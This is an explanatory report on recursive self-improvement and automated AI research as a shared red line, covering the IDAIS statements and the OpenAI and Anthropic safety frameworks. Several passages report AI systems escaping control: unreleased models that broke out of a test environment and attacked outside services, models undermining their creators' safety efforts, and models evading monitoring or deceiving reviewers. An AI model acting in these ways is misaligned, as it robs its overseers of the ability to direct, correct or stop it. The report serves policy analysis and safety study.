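# Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research as a red line shared by China and the West

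## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would a red line against it be?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next AI. The idea is about sixty years old and was only theoretical for most of that time. By 2026, leading AI companies were using their models to do a large share of their research and engineering, and scientists, companies and official bodies in China and the West had begun to write texts aimed at containing the process. These texts differ in how they define recursive self-improvement and in what they call for.

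### From one clever machine to a whole laboratory

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected machines to design all the later machines, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

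The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, credits Ray Solomonoff with the first treatment of that question, in 1985. If capability $C$ grows in proportion to itself, $dC/dt = kC$, growth is exponential. If better AI also raises the growth rate, as in $dC/dt = kC^2$, growth is hyperbolic and mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date (hence the word "singularity"). Real systems hit limits long before then, and the curve bends into an S, but nobody knows where that bend lies for AI research.

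Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition for progress to sustain itself despite this, using a reproduction number $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When $\mathcal{R}_{AI} > 1$, a gain in research ability produces enough further gains to outweigh the rising difficulty. Below 1, AI can still help researchers greatly without setting off an explosion.

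In one form of recursive self-improvement, a single program edits its own source code. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system a little like this called AIDE², an AI research agent in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The process that worries most people is wider, and the laboratory as a whole is what improves itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, with no AI rewriting itself. For example, an agent could write a faster training routine, which an automated test accepts, an engineer approves and a data centre runs. The next model is better as a result, and it writes the next routine.

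The phrase can therefore mean different things. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", a remark repeated in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. But in June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and added, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true, because Hubinger was talking about a loop that still involves people, which Anthropic's definition excludes.

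### Four stages of automation

Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI that AI systems carry out with little or no human work. It comes in degrees. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether humans or AI systems choose what to do at each point in the work, and which of them carry it out.

At the first stage, AI is a coding assistant. A person decides what to build, asks for code and checks the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes an example from Anthropic. During incidents, its security engineers give the coding tool Claude Code the error traces and documentation, and problems that took ten to fifteen minutes of manual scanning now take about a third of the time. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026,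 but a laboratory could reach that figure and still be at this stage, with people specifying every change.

At the second stage, AI runs experiments that people have chosen. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and decide how to measure it, and the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Comparing models on the same task is more informative than the absolute figures, which depend on how inefficient the starting code is and so do not translate into faster training of real models.

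At the third stage, AI also chooses the experiments. In an early example that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, the problem had an unusually clear score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

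At the fourth stage, AI trains its successor without human involvement. There is no public example of an AI doing this to produce a model better than itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tried a miniature version as an ordinary user, asking an AI in a single prompt to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did so without further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it. The exercise shows that a current system can carry out many of the steps in sequence, but not whether it could find the ideas that would make a successor better. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

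The last two stages are harder to tell apart than they seem, because people can be involved while contributing very little. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which such a process could go ahead, and its members soon found that they needed a clearer definition. It was unclear, for example, whether it counts if people only supply more hardware, or if they approve each proposed step without understanding it any longer, because the AI argues that it is safe. Any rule that depends on human approval has the same problem.

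Most published research does not cross the line. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal whose results people audit, or nobody. Nearly all the papers fall into the second group, and nearly all improve a system against a fixed outside standard. Very few also let the system rewrite that standard, which is where the safety stakes are highest, according to the survey. However, the survey covers only what laboratories publish, and the most advanced work happens inside companies.

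### Why people fear the last stages, and why developers want them

One worry is that automating AI research will weaken human oversight. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, the process will produce fewer outputs that people can read, and competition will leave less time to read them. There are already signs of this at Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Conitzer doubts that people would object even where they keep a formal veto. Experienced judges may already defer to an opaque program that labels a defendant high-risk, even though they know the setting well. An engineer would be in a much weaker position to challenge a superhuman system's case for an even more capable successor.

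Another worry is that a model could pass its flaws on to its successors. Developers already use language models to filter training data, grade answers and help with safety training, and one company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models. If the model that does the filtering and grading has a flaw in its goals, its successor learns from material that carries the flaw. Anthropic describes how the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound in this way, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. No one has shown this compounding at scale, but models do sometimes act against their developers' wishes. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment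 in July 2026, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services. This is a small case of what the texts call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Another risk is that a company whose research speeds up sharply would hold models well ahead of anything the public, its rivals or its government can examine. IFP lists economic dominance, cyber operations and mass persuasion among the uses of such a lead, and calls the risk speculative. Faster research would also leave less time to prepare defences, since jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos might arrive every week instead of rarely. Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about whether progress would accelerate like this or level off, but broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and call for preparation. In July 2026, more than 1,300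 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The companies continue because the same loop could bring large benefits. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. IFP, while arguing for caution, concedes that faster AI progress could bring economic growth and new cures. Some safety researchers hope that AI will solve the problem of aligning AI. The companies also have a commercial motive. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a company passage about Claude that describes gains in computing efficiency as an advantage that rivals find hard to copy, because each gain builds on the others. The passage also anticipates Claude finding such gains entirely by itself.

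Rivalry can keep everyone going even when they would all prefer to stop. Conitzer describes a two-player game where starting the process brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts it and expected damage $r$ to both players. Suppose the damage from two starts adds up and $r = 3/4$. Each player then gains $1 - 3/4 = 1/4$ by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends with $1 - 2 \times 3/4 = -1/2$, whereas each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which good intentions do not solve.

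If the danger is instead all or nothing, a second start adds no further damage. With $r = 3/2$, each player then does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so trust would be enough for both to hold back. In either game, the players need to know what counts as starting, and Conitzer notes that clearly defining a red line could make this a sharp decision.

### A ban, a threshold and a risk category

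A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that its proponents say must never be crossed. People use the term loosely for almost any stern statement about AI, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of rule.

A ban on a behaviour forbids a specific act, whether the AI system involved is weak or strong. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements, have called for this kind of ban on AI improving itself without human approval. The scientists have no power to impose it.

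A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer expects a model to reach it and prepares a response, so crossing it is not a violation. IFP proposes a public version, in which reaching a threshold in automated research would shift computing power and staff towards applications or safety work, though AI progress might still be much faster than today. Western developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so they decide both where the thresholds are and what happens when a model reaches them. It is difficult to recognise when a model has reached one. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a project on the subject, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring.

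A risk category identifies a danger to guard against but doesn't forbid a specific act. Chinese official bodies give this kind of warning about AI that improves itself or becomes self-aware. One of them is the standards committee TC260, which issues the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. Such warnings can matter because regulators and companies may build on them, but nobody can violate a warning as they could a ban.

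A ban might read "no AI system may carry out recursive self-improvement without human approval", and a threshold might read "when a model is capable of recursive self-improvement, its developer will strengthen security". A large laboratory whose model could train its own successor, but whose staff approve every training run, complies with the ban but must strengthen security because the model has reached the threshold. A student who leaves a small, weak model unattended overnight to rewrite and retrain itself repeatedly breaks the ban as written, even though the model is nowhere near the threshold. A standards document that listed recursive self-improvement among the dangers of AI would call for care in both cases but prohibit nothing.

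## What does the IDAIS statement forbid?

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Nearly every part of this clause has more than one reasonable meaning. Depending on which meanings a regulator chose, the clause could end automated AI research at the leading companies or allow almost all of it.

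### How the statement came about

The dialogues began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants agreed that governments should define red lines and immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reproduces their statement, which does not specify any red lines.

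The list of red lines comes from the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the first day's discussions led to the statement. On the second day the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which falls short of a commitment. The clause on copying and improvement is the first of five red lines. The others concern power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

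About two dozen people signed, and the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists their posts. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Stuart Russell of Berkeley also signed, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were among those from policy. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed in Beijing. The signatories from AI companies were all Chinese, and included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

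All of them signed as individuals, so Zhang Peng's signature does not bind Zhipu, and the statement does not bind any government. Scientists without formal power can still have some influence in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the government-supported China AI Safety and Development Association back to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. But the signatories knew they needed governments to act. They asked for the largest models and training runs to be registered, and for access to global markets to depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit.

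### An ability or an act?

The IDAIS statement says that no AI system should be "able to" improve itself, which leaves open whether the clause covers ability or only acts. If it covers ability, a model breaches it as soon as it has the skill, even if the model is never used, but if it covers only acts, the model complies until it starts improving itself.

Other parts of the statement support both readings. On power seeking, the drafters wrote that no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly, so they could word a red line to forbid an act. On cyberattacks they wrote "able to" again. The organisers' announcement also describes the aim as prohibiting the development of systems that can improve autonomously. However, the red line on deception concerns systems that mislead people about their "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". This wording implies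 that a system can be capable of crossing a line without having crossed it, which would make crossing an act.

A reading between these two fits the grammar better. The clause rules out a model being able to improve itself *without approval and assistance*. A model with the skill to train a successor still could not do so alone if no training run can start until two engineers enter their keys. The clause would then apply to the arrangements around a model as well as to the model itself. Such a safeguard would count only if the model could not bypass it. Developers can be wrong about this, as they were with the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

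Cuthbertson (2025), in *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself*, reported that researchers at Fudan University in China had seen an AI system replicate itself without human assistance. BGR (2025) pointed out that the models had copied themselves because the researchers told them to. The models crossed the IDAIS line if the statement forbids the ability to self-replicate, but not if it forbids only unapproved replication, because the researchers' instruction was a form of approval.

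### What counts as improving

A copy is fairly easy to recognise, but improvement is harder to identify, and the statement does not define it. A system clearly improves itself if it becomes more capable by changing its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is less clear whether an agent improves itself when it rewrites the code around an unchanged model, or when it keeps notes on its mistakes and does better next time. On a wide reading, the clause would even cover a recommendation system that retrains itself every night on the day's clicks.

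The signatories almost certainly did not mean that. Today in the Markets quoted Bengio at the time as saying that "no powerful AI system should cross" the red lines. But the clause omits the word "powerful" and applies to any AI system, whatever its size.

The word "itself" alone would have left a large gap. When a company's model trains the next model, the old one stays unchanged, so a lawyer could argue that nothing has improved itself. The second sentence of the clause extends the ban to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it covers Good's machine-designing machines as well as programs that edit their own code.

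Because of the word "similar", the ban can apply even if the new system is no better than its maker. It does not cover an AI that builds something much weaker, as one did when Conitzer asked it to train a language model from a single prompt. Many cases would be harder to classify because abilities do not lie on a single scale. A small model might be worse than its maker at everything except writing fast training code, the ability that matters most here. It is also unclear how much of the work an AI must do to count as "creating" the new system.

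### Approval, and assistance too

Because approval must be explicit, a company could not argue that its engineers knew what the system was doing and did not object. But the clause doesn't specify how much a single explicit approval can cover. A person might have to agree to every change before it takes effect, in which case a team of agents like Anthropic's would spend much of its time waiting. Or a manager might approve a year's programme of self-improvement in advance and not look at it again until the year is over. The clause also doesn't specify which human must approve, so it could be a regulator, a chief executive or anyone who has downloaded the model.

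"And assistance" may be the most restrictive part of the clause. A rule against driving "without a licence and insurance" normally means that a driver needs both. If the clause works the same way, people must take part as well as consent. The Fudan models had consent but no help, so they would still be in breach. So would a company that knowingly approved a fully automated run in which one model designed and trained its successor.

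The normal reading permits self-improvement only with both approval and human assistance. Someone could insist that the ban applies only when both are missing, so that either one is enough, but few people would read the driving rule that way.

The requirement's effect also depends on what counts as assistance. If supplying chips and electricity is enough, every AI system has had assistance and the requirement has no effect. If people must do a real share of the research, a company would have to keep them involved even when they had little left to contribute. This would be deliberately inefficient, but it would limit the process to the speed of the people taking part.

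### The strictest and the loosest reading

On the strictest reasonable reading, the clause forbids developers from possessing a model that can build its equal without human help, however well they guard it. The signatories also put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross a line, so a developer would have to stop training while it was still unsure whether its next model would have this ability. AI could no longer train its successor without people, but it could still choose experiments, provided that research moved only as fast as people could approve each change and do their part of the work. The ban would also cover any model that can copy its own files when given access to a command line, so it would reach well beyond the most advanced laboratories.

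On the loosest reasonable reading, the clause forbids acts but not capabilities, one approval covers a whole research programme, and providing the computers counts as assistance. This reading would still forbid an AI system from secretly training a successor or copying itself to an outside server. Those are serious dangers, but developers already have every reason to prevent them. With a single approval, a company could switch on a fully automated research programme and leave it running. The clause would in effect ban loss of control but allow recursive self-improvement as long as somebody had agreed to it.

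The signatories probably meant something in between. They wanted to avert a catastrophe, and a ban that any manager could lift once a year would do little to prevent one. But they also wanted broad access to the benefits of AI and proposed registering the largest models and training runs, which suggests that they did not want to ban many ordinary systems. A sensible middle reading, though the clause does not spell it out, is that people must agree to each new generation of model, do a real part of the work, and hold controls that the model cannot bypass.

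### The reviewer who approves everything

The statement's wording does not require the person approving a change to read or understand it. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to its own training code in a day, and one employee has to approve them. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. At ten seconds each, the employee could click through all of them in under three hours, and every change would have explicit human approval.

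This is a serious objection. Heavy workloads, deference to a more capable system and competition between companies all push reviewers to approve changes quickly, and approving a dangerous change without reading it does not make it safer.

The red line on deception partly addresses this problem by ruling out any system that can consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely it is to cross the other lines. A system that won approval through such deception would therefore be in breach. But the line offers no protection when the system doesn't deceive anyone and its reviewers are lazy or lack the expertise to assess it.

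A better reply relies on the burden of proof. The signatories wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Developers can't demonstrate that with a log of clicks. A regulator who applied the whole statement could ask how often the reviewers refuse a change, or insert some bad changes to see whether anyone notices. This reply works only where such a regulator exists, and the required proof may not yet be possible. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given red line.

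One of the signatories, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has suggested an addition that would address this problem directly. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list "human redlines" next to those for AI, along with the principle of "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". Under a rule like this, a person who approves everything unread would be the one breaking it, though "meaningful" needs a definition as badly as "approval" does.

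Approval that is only a formality still identifies someone responsible and gives that person a chance to refuse, but it offers little protection if they never have grounds to do so. The objection is right about the clause, though a regulator with real powers could answer much of it using the rest of the statement.

### What the later statements kept

In Beijing the signatories promised to build on their list at future meetings. They have met three times since without refining the clause on self-improvement.

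IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, keeps the Beijing clause by reference. It would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. It also proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. These thresholds make it more plausible that the Beijing clause forbids acts rather than capabilities, because a dangerous level of capability would now trigger a warning before any violation.

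The Venice statement also contains the dialogues' best answer to the problem of unread approvals. Above an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before any further training. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. Each approval would cover a round of training rather than a single small change. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, both signed the statement.

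The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was mainly about deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, lists the statement's three demands: safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, and research into systems that are safe by design. Self-improvement is not among them. The signatories also warned that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". If so, human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seemed in 2024, because reviewers often depend on information from the system they are reviewing.

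Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell met again in London in April 2026 and signed a declaration on AI-enabled attacks, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about cyberattacks and biological misuse. It mentions loss of control as one of the risks ahead but has no clause on self-improvement. The signatories observe that frontier systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. The same skill drives automated AI research, but they discuss it only as a hacking threat. They may not have changed their minds about the Beijing clause, since each recent meeting has had its own theme. Still, they left self-improvement out in the same month that Anthropic published results from agents that designed their own experiments.

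### How the Global Call reworded the clause

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profits, began at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue from the Beijing group, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. BAAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as organisations. But the text doesn't mention self-improvement. It appears only in the campaign's FAQ, as an example of a possible red line, and the organisers add that they are not focused on endorsing any specific one.

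The wording has changed along the way:

| Source | What it rules out | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | A system "able to copy or improve itself" | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* | Developing systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve" | Not stated |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" | "explicit human authorization" |
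| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | A system "copying or improving itself" | "human approval" |

The Global Call's version is clearer in one way, because banning the development of systems "capable of" something is plainly about ability. The word "significantly" exempts minor self-tuning, though someone would have to decide what is significant. The biggest change is that it omits "assistance", so a company that knowingly authorises a fully automated run would comply with it but breach the Beijing clause on its normal reading. It also omits the extension to new AI systems, which reopens the gap for a model that trains a successor and leaves itself unchanged. These changes may only be abridgements, but a diplomat who started from the shorter wording would be negotiating a weaker rule.

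Later texts also give improvement less prominence than copying. The Global Call and the article on the OECD's site both list their versions of the red line under "autonomous self-replication". The World Economic Forum (2025) refers to the Beijing statement and gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, but does not mention improvement.

The OECD article argues that this red line is easier to define than one on power seeking because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes". This argument is convincing for copying but much less so for improvement, and it leaves open what counts as approval. The article also holds that an AI system should never cross a behavioural red line "even if explicitly instructed to do so". But every version of the red line that mentions people allows self-improvement with their consent, so the clause is closer to a licensing rule than to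 an absolute prohibition.

More recent discussions have been broader still. The Future Society, one of the two non-profits behind the Global Call, groups possible red lines into seven domains, including loss of control, in its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The report says the specific lines it lists had notable support but "do not represent full consensus among participants".

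## When do Western developers' safety frameworks react to AI that does AI research?

The IDAIS clause depends on whether people approved an improvement and helped to make it. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend mostly on how far AI can do the companies' research or speed it up. Each framework sets levels at which the company will do more to keep its models safe. OpenAI promises tighter security once AI works like a good assistant to every researcher, and a halt once AI can do the research by itself or makes progress five times as fast. Anthropic reacts when the pace of progress doubles. In November 2026 it said it had reached that point, and its policy did not require it to stop.

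### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The previous edition grouped self-improvement under "model autonomy" with an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI separated them in April 2025, on the grounds that AI research could accelerate rapidly and be hard to track. It set thresholds for self-improvement but not for self-copying, which it listed as a danger to study further. IDAIS's first red line covers both, so the framework has thresholds for only half of it.

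A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as researchers get used to better tools. A laboratory could reach this level while its staff still choose and design every experiment, with AI that only runs the experiments or perhaps even with a very good coding assistant.

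OpenAI must then bring its security up to a set standard, which makes the model harder to steal. This is the only duty the framework attaches specifically to self-improvement at High. For hacking, OpenAI also wants safeguards against the model pursuing the wrong goals before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. The framework lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response whenever a model is High in any category, so self-improvement is partly covered too. The High level is mainly a warning. OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

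A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The first is an AI agent that is better than humans at a research scientist's work. The second is a model that brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

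The speed-up is a late signal. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it triggers anything. That figure is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. But the objection applies only to the speed-up, because an agent that outperformed human scientists would put the model at Critical immediately, provided OpenAI recognised that it did.

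At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a red line on automated research, and it applies even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. However, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard and meeting it, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, criticized the company for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities, though a halt is a sensible default until it does.

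OpenAI also makes these decisions internally. Staff test each model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs the test scores along with the other evidence, so no single result is decisive. It then recommends safeguards to top leadership, who can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to.

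OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These are real restrictions, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause is about safeguards, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could use it to end a halt early. If it could, then in Conitzer's game one player could release the other from its promise by starting.

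OpenAI has not announced that any model is Critical for self-improvement. In April 2025 it launched o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the current framework, and found both below High in all three categories. By August 2026, OpenAI was writing as if its models had come much closer to the thresholds, including those for self-improvement. According to the LessWrong post, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the report on a later model, GPT-5.5, listed no outside evaluators, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of where its models stand.

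### What a halt looked like in practice

OpenAI has had to act on a Critical level once, for hacking, where the framework calls for the same halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached that level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

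Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical for hacking, the first to reach that level in any category, and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

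OpenAI stopped the parts of its work on Astra that fell short of its new controls and continued with others, although the framework alone might have led readers to expect a full halt. OpenAI could reply that it specified those controls almost immediately, so the condition for a full halt no longer applied. Either way, a halt triggered by self-improvement would probably also be partial and last weeks rather than years.

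Still, the framework affected what OpenAI did. The company reported considerable costs and delays, and estimated that monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. One of the new rules is a better human check than the approval clause in the IDAIS statement. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer who is overloaded or unsure therefore stops the work, whereas the same reviewer might approve it without checking if the rule only required approval.

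OpenAI promised in August to revise its framework to cover training as well as release. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the IDAIS scientists also asked for in Venice, but OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational" and is still working on the rules.

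OpenAI is also trying to build much of what its Critical level describes, so it is not treating that level as a red line. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, puts an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop.

### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026), and the newer document puts parts of it into a form that regulators can use. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

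It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives self-improvement as one of the possible causes. It then describes three tiers:

| Tier | How well the model works | How well it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably finishes complex tasks, but not at an expert's level | Deceives only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted |
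| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

These tiers depend on both a model's skill and its stealth. A model that could do all of OpenAI's research while people could still follow every step would meet the skill part of Tier 3 but not the stealth part. It would be Critical under the older framework for its research ability, but its tier for loss of control would be uncertain. It is reasonable to worry both about research moving too fast for people to oversee, which the older framework covers, and about a model escaping oversight, which the newer one covers.

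The duties are milder than at Critical. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. The document mainly covers released models, along with some internal ones that might get around their controls. The limited coverage of internal models matters because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

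### How Anthropic replaced its older levels

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher (Anthropic 2026, revision history). It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate what the company calls effective scaling, roughly the rate at which models gain from more computing and better methods.

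The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to write an affirmative case for any model that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. More generally, when a model passed a threshold that called for stronger safeguards, Anthropic could deploy it only once those safeguards were in place.

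On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower level, AI R&D-4. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on this determination.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the unilateral commitments to pause if safeguards fell behind. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it will do by itself, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Critics could reasonably suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models reached it, although the rewrite changed far more than this threshold, and the old test gave little protection once Anthropic could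 no longer apply it with confidence.

A model reaches the new threshold when AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. After readers asked what had to double, version 3.1 clarified in April that it is progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. If AI lets researchers write code twice as fast but they still wait just as long for experiments to finish, the pace of progress has not doubled. The same version states that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds no obligation because any company has that freedom.

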